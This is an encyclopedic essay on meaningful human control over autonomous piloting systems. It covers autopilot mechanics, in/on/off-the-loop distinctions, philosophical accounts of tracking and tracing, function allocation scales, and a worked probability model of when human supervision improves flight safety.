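# Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Piloting Systems in Aircraft and Spacecraft

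## Autonomous piloting and the demand for meaningful human control

An autonomous piloting system selects and carries out flight actions without a person commanding each one. It may control a vehicle's path, speed or attitude (the way it points relative to the horizon or a target), or perform a whole manoeuvre such as a landing or docking. Airliners, light aircraft, drones and crewed space capsules all carry equipment that does some of this. Regulators, space agencies and ethicists still ask that people keep control that is more than a formality, usually called *meaningful human control*. Roughly, people have it when they can influence what the system does, understand it well enough to do so, and can fairly be held responsible for the result. Philosophers disagree about the exact conditions.

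### What the equipment does

An autopilot moves the controls to reach and hold targets that a pilot has set. Suppose an air traffic controller tells a pilot to fly due west, on a heading of 270 degrees. The pilot turns a knob to 270 and presses a button to engage heading mode. A mode determines which targets the automation pursues and how it responds to the pilot's inputs. A computer called the flight director uses the current heading and bank angle to calculate which way to turn, how far, and how steeply to bank, usually at 30 degrees or less. Motors called servos then move the control surfaces, the hinged panels on the wings and tail. The aircraft holds this heading until someone changes the setting. *Automated Flight Control*, a chapter in a US Federal Aviation Administration handbook for pilots, warns that in this mode the autopilot ignores any route the pilot has programmed.

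The flight management computer guides the aircraft along its route. The pilot enters a series of waypoints, and the computer gives the autopilot a course to each one in turn. On many light aircraft, the system steers only left and right, and the pilot has to control altitude separately. Airliner systems usually plan the climb, descent and speed as well.

Fly-by-wire control is separate from the autopilot, so a pilot can fly a fly-by-wire aircraft entirely by hand. In older designs, cables, rods or hydraulic lines connect the pilot's controls to the control surfaces. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the stick sends an electrical signal to computers, which calculate how far each surface should move. Designers can program these computers to limit any command that would take the aircraft outside safe speeds, angles or loads.

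During an automatic landing, the aircraft follows radio beams from the runway that mark the centreline and the descent path. Close to the ground, it uses a radio altimeter to time the flare, the raising of the nose that softens the touchdown. Airlines rely on automatic landing most in fog. *Category II and III ILS*, a chapter from a US Air Force manual on low-visibility approaches, describes automatic touchdown with no pilot intervention as the primary method in the poorest visibility. Under its guidance, pilots should still expect to intervene if they suspect that the aircraft is performing badly or will miss the touchdown zone. Some systems are *fail-operational*, which Uruguay's civil aviation authority, DINACIA, defines as able to complete the approach, flare and landing with the parts that still work after a failure.

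Automatic docking works similarly, but with thrusters instead of control surfaces. Sensors measure the distance to the other craft, the closing speed and any misalignment, and a computer fires the thrusters to bring all three within tolerance before contact. Unlike an aeroplane on final approach, a spacecraft can often stop short and wait.

When the autopilot flies west until the tanks are empty, a person has chosen the goal and the machine works out the control movements. Other systems also select the goal. In December 2025 a Beechcraft King Air, a twin-engine turboprop, lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet. According to Flying's *Garmin's Autoland Passes First Real-World Test*, its Garmin Autoland emergency landing system activated automatically, selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed there while two conscious pilots monitored it. Garmin said this was the system's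 first use in an emergency, according to ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025).

No sharp line separates the two kinds. Many ordinary autopilots have a function called altitude capture. The pilot sets a rate of climb and a target altitude, and near that altitude the autopilot switches modes without further command. The autopilot makes this small choice itself, within limits the pilot set. Asking who or what selects each action is therefore more useful than classifying a whole aircraft as autonomous or not.

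### In, on and off the loop

Writers most often describe the human's role in terms of a control loop, but the image is vague. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, instead define the role by its causal effect on the system's output. A person is *in the loop* if the system cannot produce its output without their contribution, and *on the loop* if the system produces its output by default and the person can only prevent or change it. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, adds the remaining case from military usage, *off the loop*, for systems that nobody can guide or override once they are under way.

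Take an aircraft on an automatic approach in fog, 200 feet above the runway.

- **In the loop:** the system will land only if the pilot presses a button to approve. If the pilot does nothing, the aircraft abandons the approach and climbs away.
- **On the loop:** the system will land unless the pilot stops it. The pilot watches the instruments and can disconnect the automation or order a climb. If the pilot does nothing, the aircraft lands.
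- **Off the loop:** the aircraft is a cargo drone that has lost its radio link. It will land or climb away as its software determines, and nobody can alter that now. People did influence the outcome earlier, when they chose the runway and set the weather limits.

The first two can look identical from the outside, since in both a pilot may be sitting in the same seat and watching the same display. The quickest way to tell them apart is to imagine that the pilot has fallen asleep.

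One person can hold several of these positions at once. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could respond. A claim that "the pilot is in the loop" therefore needs to specify which actions the pilot must approve. Authors also disagree about where on-the-loop control ends. Baum and Laux use "anticipatory" on-the-loop control for cases where a person sets limits in advance and can revise them after seeing how the system behaves, even though nobody can intervene during the event. Under Wood's definition, the same operation is off the loop. Readers of a safety document that uses "on the loop" therefore need to check whether anyone could actually have intervened.

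Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have long used "out of the loop" to describe an operator's loss of awareness. *Human control of AI systems* defines it as having little or no awareness of the situation, and being slow to identify a problem or unable to respond to it properly. Its examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of the Air France flight from Rio to Paris. "Loss of awareness" is a plainer name for this state of mind, whereas being off the loop depends on what the design allows the operator to do. Either can occur without the other. A pilot who approves every landing by reflex is in the loop but has lost awareness. An engineer who can watch a drone's telemetry but cannot send it a command is off the loop, even if they understand the situation perfectly.

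### Where the phrase came from

The demand for *meaningful* control started with weapons. In 2011 the UK Ministry of Defence published a doctrine note on unmanned aircraft. The ministry wrote that it would take only a small technical step to let such an aircraft fire based on its own sensors, without reference to a human authority, and that this would be lawful if the system could be shown to respect the laws of war. Meanwhile, ministers were assuring Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. This mismatch prompted the British campaign group Article 36 to publish *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper that called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Wood credits the phrase to Richard Moyes of Article 36.

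Article 36 set out three requirements for meaningful human control. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target, the context and the likely effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action. Those who weigh the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. The group considered it clearly insufficient for someone only to set the mission's parameters beforehand. In November 2013, in its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013), it asked diplomats in Geneva at what point human control over a weapon stops being meaningful.

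Three years later, Roff and Moyes (2016) made the reasoning more explicit in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. They start from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all, and that a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, without understanding what is going on, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. They then list what strengthens human control over technology in general: predictable, reliable and transparent equipment, accurate information for the user, timely action with a chance to intervene, and accountability. They acknowledge that "meaningful" mainly marks a concept that still needs an agreed definition.

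That openness helped the phrase spread. Wood traces its spread into medicine, driverless vehicles and artificial intelligence generally. Delegates at the UN talks on autonomous weapons have since switched to "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Wood thinks this is probably because some states had come to see the older wording as too political. Wood also objects that some versions of the demand amount to a disguised ban on any system that runs unsupervised.

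*Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that people began to repeat the phrase "meaningful human control" without "over individual attacks", which left it unclear what humans were supposed to control. The phrase is similarly unclear in aviation, where control over a flight, over the decision to land and over each movement of the elevator are very different demands. A pilot might meet the first while having no part in the last.

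Requiring human approval also has different consequences for aircraft than for weapons. If nobody authorises an attack, the weapon does not fire, which is usually the cautious outcome. If a pilot withholds approval for a landing when the aeroplane is 200 feet above the runway, it still has to fly some other manoeuvre, and climbing back into fog with little fuel may be more dangerous than landing. Any system that requires a pilot's approval therefore also needs a default action for when the pilot does not respond.

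### Two fallible controllers

Operators use automation to reduce human error, but they keep human pilots because automation can also fail. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* recounts that designers brought automation into cockpits to meet safety and performance requirements. Since the 1980s, automation has taken over more and more of the flight. Yet according to *Tracing Pilots' Situation Assessment by Neuroadaptive Cognitive Modeling*, aircraft still depend on their pilots to resolve critical situations, including those caused by system malfunctions.

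When the arrangement works, the crew and the autonomous system compensate for each other's failures. Loss of cabin pressure at 23,000 feet can impair a crew's judgement within minutes, which is a good reason to have a system that can land the aircraft without them. Two alert pilots can guard against the system's mistakes by monitoring it, provided they can still take back control.

Pairing a pilot with an autopilot can also make an error worse. An autopilot will carry out a pilot's mistaken command. The FAA cautions that if a pilot commands a steeper climb than the engines can sustain, the autopilot will fly the aircraft into a stall, in which the wings no longer produce enough lift. The two can also work against each other even when neither does anything that looks unreasonable. If a pilot pushes or pulls on the controls to "help" while the autopilot is holding an altitude, the autopilot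 adjusts the trim, the setting that balances the aircraft, in the opposite direction, and may continue until the trim reaches its limit. The FAA attributes "more than a few" losses of control and crashes to this kind of interference, but gives no count.

In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation, which Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) restate in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*: the more an automated system can do, the more the operator's skill and awareness fade, so the operator is least prepared when the need is greatest. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* attributes part of the problem to reliability itself. Operators become passive supervisors of machines that very rarely fail, and the few interventions still required of them are critical. Improving an autopilot's reliability may therefore make the pilot less reliable.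 The pilot is still needed because rare failures remain, but having a person in the cockpit does not show that they can catch those failures. A safety assessment therefore has to consider the pilot and autopilot together.

### Where things stand in 2026

Commercial airliners still fly with two pilots, as Realtid's Swedish report *En pilot i cockpit* noted early in the year. In 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) found that nobody could yet show single-pilot concepts to be as safe. Some drones fly their routes automatically while a person supervises from the ground, and air taxis may follow. In the World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions, who gives AI the authority* (2026), Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong warns that a person can be formally responsible for such a flight but lack the time or the technical means to affect it.

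Automatic docking with people aboard is routine in orbit. A SpaceX Dragon capsule carrying four astronauts docked autonomously with the International Space Station on 14 February (SunStar, *SpaceX Crew-12 docks with ISS*, 2026). The next crew arrived on 1 October, less than eight hours after launch (Wall, *Record breaker! SpaceX Crew-13 astronauts dock at ISS less than 8 hours*, 2026).

Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that Europe's aviation safety agency, EASA, is moving towards specific requirements for each area in which aviation uses AI. EASA also planned a survey for this year asking the public how much control people should keep over automated systems, and whether operators must be able to intervene at any moment. Money.ro's *Putem avea încredere în zborurile de pasageri asistate de inteligența artificială?* explains that the answers will inform EASA's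 guidance, but that a system will still have to pass certification even if the public supports it.

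## When human control counts as meaningful

How much control people should keep over a flight depends on what they want the control for. One purpose is safety, since a person may catch the machine's errors. Another is responsibility, so that somebody can fairly answer for the result. People may also want to make certain value judgments themselves, such as how much danger to impose on a town to protect the passengers overhead. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) cites a proposal by Amoroso and Tamburrini on weapons that gives the human a role for each purpose: to act as a fail-safe, to attract accountability and to exercise moral agency.

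These purposes can call for different designs. In the last seconds of an automatic landing in fog, everyone wants a soft touchdown on the centreline. If pilots who intervene at 50 feet spoil more landings than they save, it is safer to leave the machine alone. Responsibility doesn't require the pilot's hands on the controls either, because a manager who approved the system and understood its limits could answer for it. But if a passenger has chest pains, and the aircraft can either continue to its destination or land sooner at a small airport with a difficult approach, somebody has to decide how much risk the other passengers should accept for one person. A computer can work out the flying times, but a person must make that decision during the flight, or someone with the authority must have set a rule beforehand.

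How to measure the success of human control depends on its purpose. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity that reduces risk, and they judge it by whether harm becomes rarer and less severe. For Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, control is meant to avoid responsibility gaps, in which no moral agent is responsible for what happened. An autopilot that never crashes but that nobody understands could prevent harm and still leave a responsibility gap. If a captain willingly answers for an unreliable aircraft, someone is responsible, but the risk of harm remains.

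### Guidance control

The most developed account of meaningful control draws on a theory of human responsibility. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza (1998) argued that a person can be responsible for an action even if earlier causes fully explain it, but that this responsibility requires *guidance control*. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out the two conditions for guidance control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

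The process that produces the action must be *moderately reason-responsive*, meaning that in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances, the person would recognise a strong reason to act differently and act on it. Someone with severe agoraphobia who sees a stranger collapse in the street may recognise that they ought to help but be unable to leave the house. The process must also be *the agent's own*. People make it their own when they see that their choices affect the world, accept that others may praise or blame them for those choices, and have good evidence for both beliefs. If you settle an important question by tossing a coin, you can't blame the coin, because you chose to rely on it.

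Fischer and Ravizza imagine different situations to find out what the actual process is like, not whether the person could have brought those situations about. The same method works for a pilot who presses "approve" at the end of every automatic approach. If the pilot would still press the button with a fuel truck in plain view on the runway, the approvals don't respond to reasons, even on days when the runway is clear and the landing goes well.

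### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory of guidance control by treating the machine as part of the process through which people act. They adapt each of its two parts into a necessary condition for meaningful human control.

The *tracking* condition adapts reason-responsiveness: the system must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take the word from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have changed had the facts been different. Applied to a sensor that looks for obstructions on a runway, the test has two parts:

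- If the runway were clear, the system would not register an obstruction.
- If the runway were obstructed, the system would register one.

Good results alone don't show that a system is under meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies without error. Researchers then found that it was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labeled a husky in snow as a wolf. A landing system trained only at airports in dry countries could have a similar fault that years of safe landings there would not reveal.

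Tracking requires a system to detect the relevant facts and to respond to them as people's reasons require. If the truck on the runway is a reason not to land, the aircraft must not land. Because some machines give probabilities instead of certainties, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask for a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose, though they don't specify a number. They also point out that designers can improve tracking by simplifying the surroundings. Separate lanes would keep cyclists away from a self-driving car that handles them badly, and an air corridor closed to other traffic would keep other aircraft away from a drone.

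For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a system can be under meaningful human control without responding to its operator's reasons, provided that it responds to the relevant reasons of someone else, such as a designer or a legislator. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later arranged these reasons on a scale, which Calvert summarises. *Proximal* reasons lie close to the operation and concern how to carry out a strategy, while *distal* reasons lie further away and explain why anyone adopted the strategy. A pilot who turns left to avoid a storm cloud has a proximal reason, and a regulator that sets a minimum height over towns has a distal one. If the pilot tries to descend below that height to save fuel and the aircraft prevents it, the aircraft tracks the regulator's reason rather than the pilot's. Whether this counts as control depends on which reason ought to prevail, and people who accept the tracking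 condition can still disagree about that.

The *tracing* condition, which adapts ownership, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand its capabilities and possible effects, and to understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. Responsibility can trace back to an earlier moment. For example, a drunk driver may be incapable of responsible choice at the time of a crash, but they were capable when they decided to drink.

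At least one person must understand both what the system can do and their own responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's weaknesses but assume that the commanders will answer for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Although everyone acts in good faith, nobody satisfies the condition. The same could happen in aviation, which relies on long chains of people. Before a flight, a pilot should check whether the equipment will allow them to do their duty, for example to avoid a collision. But the pilot relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics for this check. If one of them failed to understand the equipment properly, responsibility may trace back to that person instead. Designers therefore have a duty to make such checks practical for the pilot.

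A system can meet both conditions and still be bad. For example, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack satisfies both, and is guilty for that reason.

### Turning the conditions into a design

The tracking and tracing conditions don't specify what an engineer should build. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) derived four more concrete properties from them and illustrated these with self-driving cars and automated hiring. They ran no trial to test whether systems with these properties stay under better control, so the properties are best used as a checklist.

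**Explicit moral limits.** Engineers already define the conditions in which a system can work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want them to define the conditions in which it *ought* to work as well. For example, a drone may be able to fly low over a school playground, but its designers still need to decide whether it should. The researchers expect these moral limits to stay blurred, because people disagree about values and many values are hard to measure. They therefore want people, rather than the machine, to decide when to depart from the limits.

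The person and the machine each need a workable representation of the task, the surroundings and what the other can do, and the two representations must be compatible. A mismatch is dangerous when the driver believes the car is in control while the car's software treats the driver as in control.

**Ability and authority to match responsibility.** Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take a rule from Flemisch and colleagues that can be written as an inequality:

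responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

A person's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and their authority should not exceed their ability to control the system, which includes having the right tools and enough time. Suppose an airline makes a pilot responsible for rejecting a bad automatic approach, and the pilot has full authority to do so, but the warning comes two seconds before impact. The pilot then has almost no ability to reject the approach, so they should bear almost no responsibility for failing to. For the same reason, final authority is of little use to a pilot who has lost awareness of what the aircraft is doing.

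A *forward link* between human decisions and machine actions exists when the people who make a morally important decision know, as they make it, that they are responsible for what follows. A *backward link* lets an investigator start from any outcome and readily find the human decisions behind it, which requires keeping records of those decisions. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that they may be asking for more than the original tracing condition did, but without records nobody could check whether a system meets that condition.

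Calvert reviewed work on weapons, cars and healthcare and arrived at nine principles. Three are tracking, tracing and the distinction between proximal and distal reasons. Calvert also asks designers to consider the whole system, including the organisations around it, to involve a broad range of the people it affects, and to make the roles of human and machine explicit. Calvert says people should use meaningful control to evaluate systems in service as well as to design new ones, and then act on what they find. For instance, a regulator might order a software change, or a pilot might improve with experience.

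The remaining principle is redundancy, and Calvert notes that the existing theory of meaningful control does not account for it. This is a serious omission in aviation, because a design could satisfy tracking and tracing through one excellent pilot and lose both as soon as that pilot faints.

Sterz and colleagues (2024) concentrate on the person who oversees the system. In their account, effective oversight requires four things of that person:

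- *Causal power:* they can actually change what the system does or prevent its effects.
- *Epistemic access:* they know enough about the system and the situation to judge whether to step in.
- *Self-control:* they can decide for themselves and act on the decision, which exhaustion or panic may prevent.
- *Fitting intentions:* they want to do the job that the role exists for.

Gaube and colleagues rely on this account when they say the ability to intervene depends on both understanding and causal influence. Self-control and fitting intentions are easier to overlook, because a better display will not supply them. A pilot may understand a storm warning and have a working override, yet use it to cancel the diversion because they want to get home.

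### Can control be complete before launch?

Most of these accounts allow a person to exercise control from a distance. Wood goes further, arguing that people can have meaningful control even of an off-the-loop weapon. Wood's example is an anti-tank weapon that finds targets by radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer. A competent commander keeps it away from building sites, or launches it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out on heavy machinery. The commander can also limit its range, set it to switch off after an hour, and require several sensors to agree before it strikes. Each restriction rules out some unwanted outcomes.

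Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the *policy loop*, in which people define the rules, and the *firing loop*, in which the weapon executes them. In Wood's view, people need to be in the policy loop. Schraagen's *Bounded Autonomy* reaches a similar position from human-factors research. It argues that machines only ever have autonomy within bounds, such as the target types an operator programs in, and that these bounds make meaningful human control possible.

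Wood therefore distinguishes two ways of using a machine. A *will-extending* system carries out an intention its user has already formed, and the user understands the machine well enough to foresee roughly what it will do. A *will-offloading* system replaces the user's judgment. Wood's main example is software that recommends targets to a human analyst. It can't fire anything, and a person approves every strike, but people who trust it more than themselves may pass on its recommendations without judging them for themselves. A machine with a person in the loop can therefore be under less human control than one with nobody in the loop. In a cockpit, software that proposes a diversion airport could become will-offloading if crews always accept its first suggestion.

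Wood acknowledges that the argument holds only if users are competent and act in good faith, and if the machine does not keep learning after launch. If it did, its users could no longer foresee what it would do.

Wood also rejects tracking as a requirement for control, using the example of a smart thermostat. It keeps an office comfortable for its owner, who can change the settings only in the early morning. The owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room. A visiting colleague has a medical condition and may fall ill in the cold. The thermostat can't detect or respond to this moral reason. Wood concludes that the owner still controls the thermostat and simply forgot about the colleague. If control required machines to track moral reasons, people would lack control over most of their tools.

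A defender of tracking can answer that the condition applies to the person and the machine together. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explicitly include the human operators in the system whose behaviour must respond to reasons. The owner could have taken the visitor into account that morning, so the system was able to respond to that reason even though the owner forgot once. The thermostat itself doesn't have to recognise illness. Wood has some grounds for the stricter reading, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also complain that autonomous weapons themselves can't follow the reasoning that the law requires. But that complaint concerns chaotic battlefields, where a commander couldn't have covered every case in advance.

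The two views give different answers if the colleague arrives unannounced at noon. On Wood's view, the owner still controls the thermostat, just as a rifleman controls a rifle although the wind may move the bullet. On the tracking view, the room is out of control in one respect, because nobody can make it respond to the colleague's illness. The tracking view is more useful to a designer because it identifies the missing part, a way to change the temperature after the morning. But if the "system" includes enough people, almost any machine will respond to at least one person's reasons, so the tracking condition is a useful test only if designers list the relevant reasons in advance.

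### From weapons to passengers

Wood writes mainly about weapons and expects the argument to need changes in other fields. Wood also quotes the view that solutions acceptable for weapons may be at least as acceptable in fields that are no riskier, such as transport, but missiles and airliners differ in more than risk.

An aircraft can't simply stop as a weapon can. Its destination may close or a passenger may stop breathing before it reaches somewhere to land, and nobody can foresee every such event at departure. Wood accepts that weapon users need more extensive precautions as the time and distance between launch and effect increase, and both are large on a ten-hour flight.

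A weapon also carries out the intentions of the commander who launches it. On a passenger flight, an airline could set every limit competently and the aircraft could carry out the airline's intentions exactly, yet passengers might still have no way to influence the flight for urgent reasons of their own. Tracking can include the reasons of passengers and people on the ground, because the relevant reasons need not belong to whoever launched the machine, but it doesn't settle how much weight each party's reasons should get.

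If a pilot collapses and a passenger activates an emergency landing system, that passenger probably has no idea how it chooses a runway. The people who designed, installed and approved the system must therefore supply the understanding that Wood expects of a user. Limits set before take-off may be enough for a cargo drone on a short flight over water. A passenger aircraft also needs a way to respond to reasons for changing what it does that arise in flight, through a pilot, a person on the ground or a sensor that can detect them.

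### Why a person in the loop may not be enough

Meaningful human control doesn't necessarily require someone to approve every action. In *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, Davidovic (2022) accepts the aims behind requiring a human in the loop, but gives three reasons why doing so may not achieve them.

Some systems work better without a human in control. Ship defences, for example, may have to respond faster than a person can. If the purpose of human control is safety, keeping a human who makes the system less safe is very hard to justify.

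Testing can also weaken the human control it is supposed to confirm. In a thought experiment, Davidovic imagines a system that identifies targets more accurately than people do. The testers distrust it whenever an object resembling a school bus appears nearby, so the developers remove the distracting information, and the testers then agree with the machine more often. The change improves accuracy by making the person more likely to comply. Greater agreement does no harm when the machine is right, but it becomes a serious concern if people also stop rejecting the machine's mistakes. Developers of a system that advises pilots on landing could check for this by including bad recommendations in their trials and counting how many the pilots reject.

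Davidovic's last argument is that there may be no moral difference between choosing one target and defining a class of targets in advance, if the information is equally good. In flight, the comparable choices are picking a landing site during an emergency and approving a list of sites beforehand. The information is often not equally good in these cases, because a pilot in the air may know about smoke, ice or a blocked runway that nobody could have known about when drawing up the list.

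### One failing engine, three arrangements

In one hypothetical case, a single-engine aircraft with one pilot and six passengers is on an automatic approach to its destination when the engine begins to lose power. The software must pick another landing site. Town airfield is four minutes away, with a short runway and houses beneath the approach. Valley airfield is nine minutes away, with a long runway among fields, but the engine may not last that long. The designers set the software to favour the people on board and to estimate the danger on the ground from a census map. It selects Town. The map doesn't show the two thousand people attending a fair in the field beside Town's runway.

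Consider three ways in which people might have arranged control of this flight:

- **Informed pilot:** the pilot has heard about the fair on the radio, knows that the map omits temporary crowds, and has thirty seconds to select Valley instead.
- **Advance limits:** nobody can change the site in flight. The operator knew about the gap in the map, checked that morning for events near every site, found none and accepted responsibility. The organisers moved the fair to Town after take-off.
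- **Misplaced trust:** the pilot has heard about the fair and has the same thirty seconds, but believes that the software allows for crowds and always leaves them to it. The designers knew that it doesn't, and assumed that pilots would deal with crowds.

| Account | Informed pilot | Advance limits | Misplaced trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Met: the fair can change the landing site | Not met for the fair: nobody can act on it | Not met: no crowd would change the pilot's choice |
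| Tracing | Met by the pilot | Met by the operator | Not met: nobody both understands the gap and expects to answer for it |
| Four properties | Met if the designers recorded how they weighed passengers against people on the ground | Not met: nobody can bring the flight back within its moral limits | Not met: the pilot has a false picture of the software |
| Sterz and colleagues | Met if the pilot stays calm and cares about everyone at risk | Not met in flight: nobody has causal power | Not met: the pilot lacks essential knowledge |
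| Wood | Met | Met: a competent operator set the limits | Not met: the pilot doesn't understand the tool |

The accounts differ on whether the flight with advance limits is under meaningful control. Someone who cares mainly about responsibility may accept it, because the operator understood the risk and will answer for it, but someone who wants people to make the value judgment during the emergency will not. The accounts agree that the flight with misplaced trust lacks meaningful control, even though its pilot has a button and time to press it. A regulator who asked only whether a pilot could intervene would approve the flight with misplaced trust and reject the one with advance limits.

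Informing the pilot is not a complete solution either. By Calvert's redundancy principle, the design must also cope if the pilot loses consciousness. On safety grounds alone, Davidovic would want to know whether pilots with thirty seconds choose better than the software, which trials and calculation would have to settle. A pilot who turns towards Valley also risks seven lives on a failing engine to protect a crowd, when the designers had chosen to favour the people on board. The accounts can help ensure that someone entitled to make this choice makes it knowingly, but they do not determine which choice is right.

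### Requirements a designer could write down

1. For each flight action that the system can select, state whether people want control over it for safety, for responsibility or to make a value judgment.
2. List the facts that must be able to change the action, and the sensor, setting or person through which each fact would do so.
3. List the relevant facts that the software can't detect. Assign each one to a named role, or set an operating limit that keeps the vehicle away from it.
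4. Name at least one person who understands the system's capabilities and weaknesses and has accepted that they will answer for its effects.
5. Give nobody responsibility beyond their authority, or authority beyond their ability. Count the time available as part of ability.
6. Where a person must approve or reject a proposal, show in trials that they reject bad ones.
7. Record who decided how to weigh one group's safety against another's, and when, so that an investigator can trace an action back to that decision.
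8. Specify what the vehicle does if the person who should act can't.

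## Choosing whether a human approves, supervises or stays out

A pilot can be in the loop for some actions and on the loop for others, so a designer has to choose an arrangement for each function, such as holding a course, picking a runway or flaring before touchdown. Engineers call this choice *function allocation*.

### Dividing the work

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air navigation and traffic control for the US National Research Council. It compared what people and machines did well, and engineers still call this comparison the *Fitts list*. People were better at noticing faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long ago and exercising judgment. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, calculating and doing several things at once. A designer who follows the list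 gives each task to whichever of the two does it better.

Some entries are out of date, since software can now detect many patterns that only people could recognise in 1951. Comparing skills also helps little with tasks that exist only because people and machines share the work. A machine may fly an approach more precisely than a pilot, but then somebody has to watch the machine, and people are poor monitors. Amy Pritchett, head of aerospace engineering at Penn State University, traced that warning to a 1951 National Research Council report at a conference this year, according to Aerospace America (2026). She argued that designers should explicitly coordinate the roles of human and machine as well as divide them. For example, a machine that takes over a function should show what it is doing and alert a person that it needs help as it nears its limits. In her view, most autonomous systems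 can't detect those limits.

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying undersea robots, proposed a scale of ten levels in 1978. Later writers usually give it in roughly this form:

1. The person does everything.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. The computer narrows them to a few.
4. The computer suggests one.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
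6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only if asked.
9. The computer acts and decides whether to inform the person.
10. The computer decides everything and ignores the person.

Up to level 5, nothing happens without a person, so the person is in the loop. At level 6, the person is on the loop. At levels 7 to 9, the person is on the loop only if they can still change the result, which a pilot can't do if they learn of a landing after touchdown. At level 10, the person is off the loop.

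A single level rarely describes a whole system. An aircraft may measure its own height without any help, yet need a pilot's permission to land. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore split each task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. Each stage can have its own level. Here is one possible arrangement for an automatic approach and landing in fog:

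| Stage | The machine's part | The pilot's part |
|---|---|---|
| Acquire information | Measures height and position relative to the runway's radio beams | Adds what the sensors miss, such as a radio report of a truck on the runway |
| Analyse information | Calculates whether the aircraft will touch down in the right place | Checks the result against a separate instrument |
| Decide | Proposes to land | In the loop: approves at 200 feet, or the aircraft climbs away |
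| Act | Flares, touches down and steers along the centreline | On the loop: watches, and can order a climb |

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens suggested judging such an arrangement first by its effects on people, including their workload, awareness and skill, and then by the machine's reliability and the harm a wrong action would do. The stages help a designer describe the options, but choosing between them also requires a way to compare the machine's errors with the person's.

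### When a supervisor makes a flight safer

Suppose a machine can perform a function either alone or under a supervisor who can override it. Three probabilities determine which is safer:

- *m* is the chance per flight that the machine alone would cause a catastrophe.
- *r* is the chance that the supervisor corrects the machine in time when it would otherwise cause one.
- *f* is the chance that the supervisor wrongly intervenes and ruins a flight that the machine would have completed safely.

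A supervised flight can end in catastrophe in two ways. Either the machine fails and the supervisor doesn't correct it, which has probability m(1 − r), or the machine would have succeeded and the supervisor causes the catastrophe, which has probability (1 − m)f. Adding them gives:

supervised risk = m(1 − r) + (1 − m)f

Without a supervisor, the risk is m. Subtracting the supervised risk from m leaves mr − (1 − m)f, which is the risk the supervisor removes minus the risk the supervisor adds. Supervision therefore makes the flight safer only if:

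m × r > (1 − m) × f

Take two landing systems, one basic and one refined, with the same supervisor. All the numbers here are invented. The supervisor catches 80% of the machine's catastrophic failures (r = 0.8) and ruins one good flight in a million (f = 0.000001). The basic system alone would cause a catastrophe once in 100,000 flights (m = 0.00001), and the refined system once in ten million (m = 0.0000001). Over ten million flights, the expected numbers of catastrophes are:

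| | Basic system | Refined system |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 100 | 1 |
| Supervised: machine failures that the supervisor misses | 20 | 0.2 |
| Supervised: good flights that the supervisor ruins | 10 | 10 |
| Supervised: total | 30 | 10.2 |

With the basic system, supervision cuts the risk per flight from 0.00001 to about 0.000003. With the refined system, supervision raises the risk to about ten times that of the machine alone. The supervisor is equally skilled in both cases, but with the refined system has very few failures to catch and still has just as many chances to cause one by intervening in a flight that was going well.

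The break-even point is m = f/(r + f), which is very close to f/r because f is so small. For this supervisor it is 0.00000125, or one catastrophe in 800,000 flights. Even if the supervisor were trained to catch every failure, the refined arrangement would not break even, because the ten ruined flights would remain. The designer would have to reduce f to less than one in 12.5 million, perhaps by limiting what the supervisor can do. For example, a pilot who can only order a standard climb has fewer ways to wreck a landing than one who can take the controls at 20 feet.

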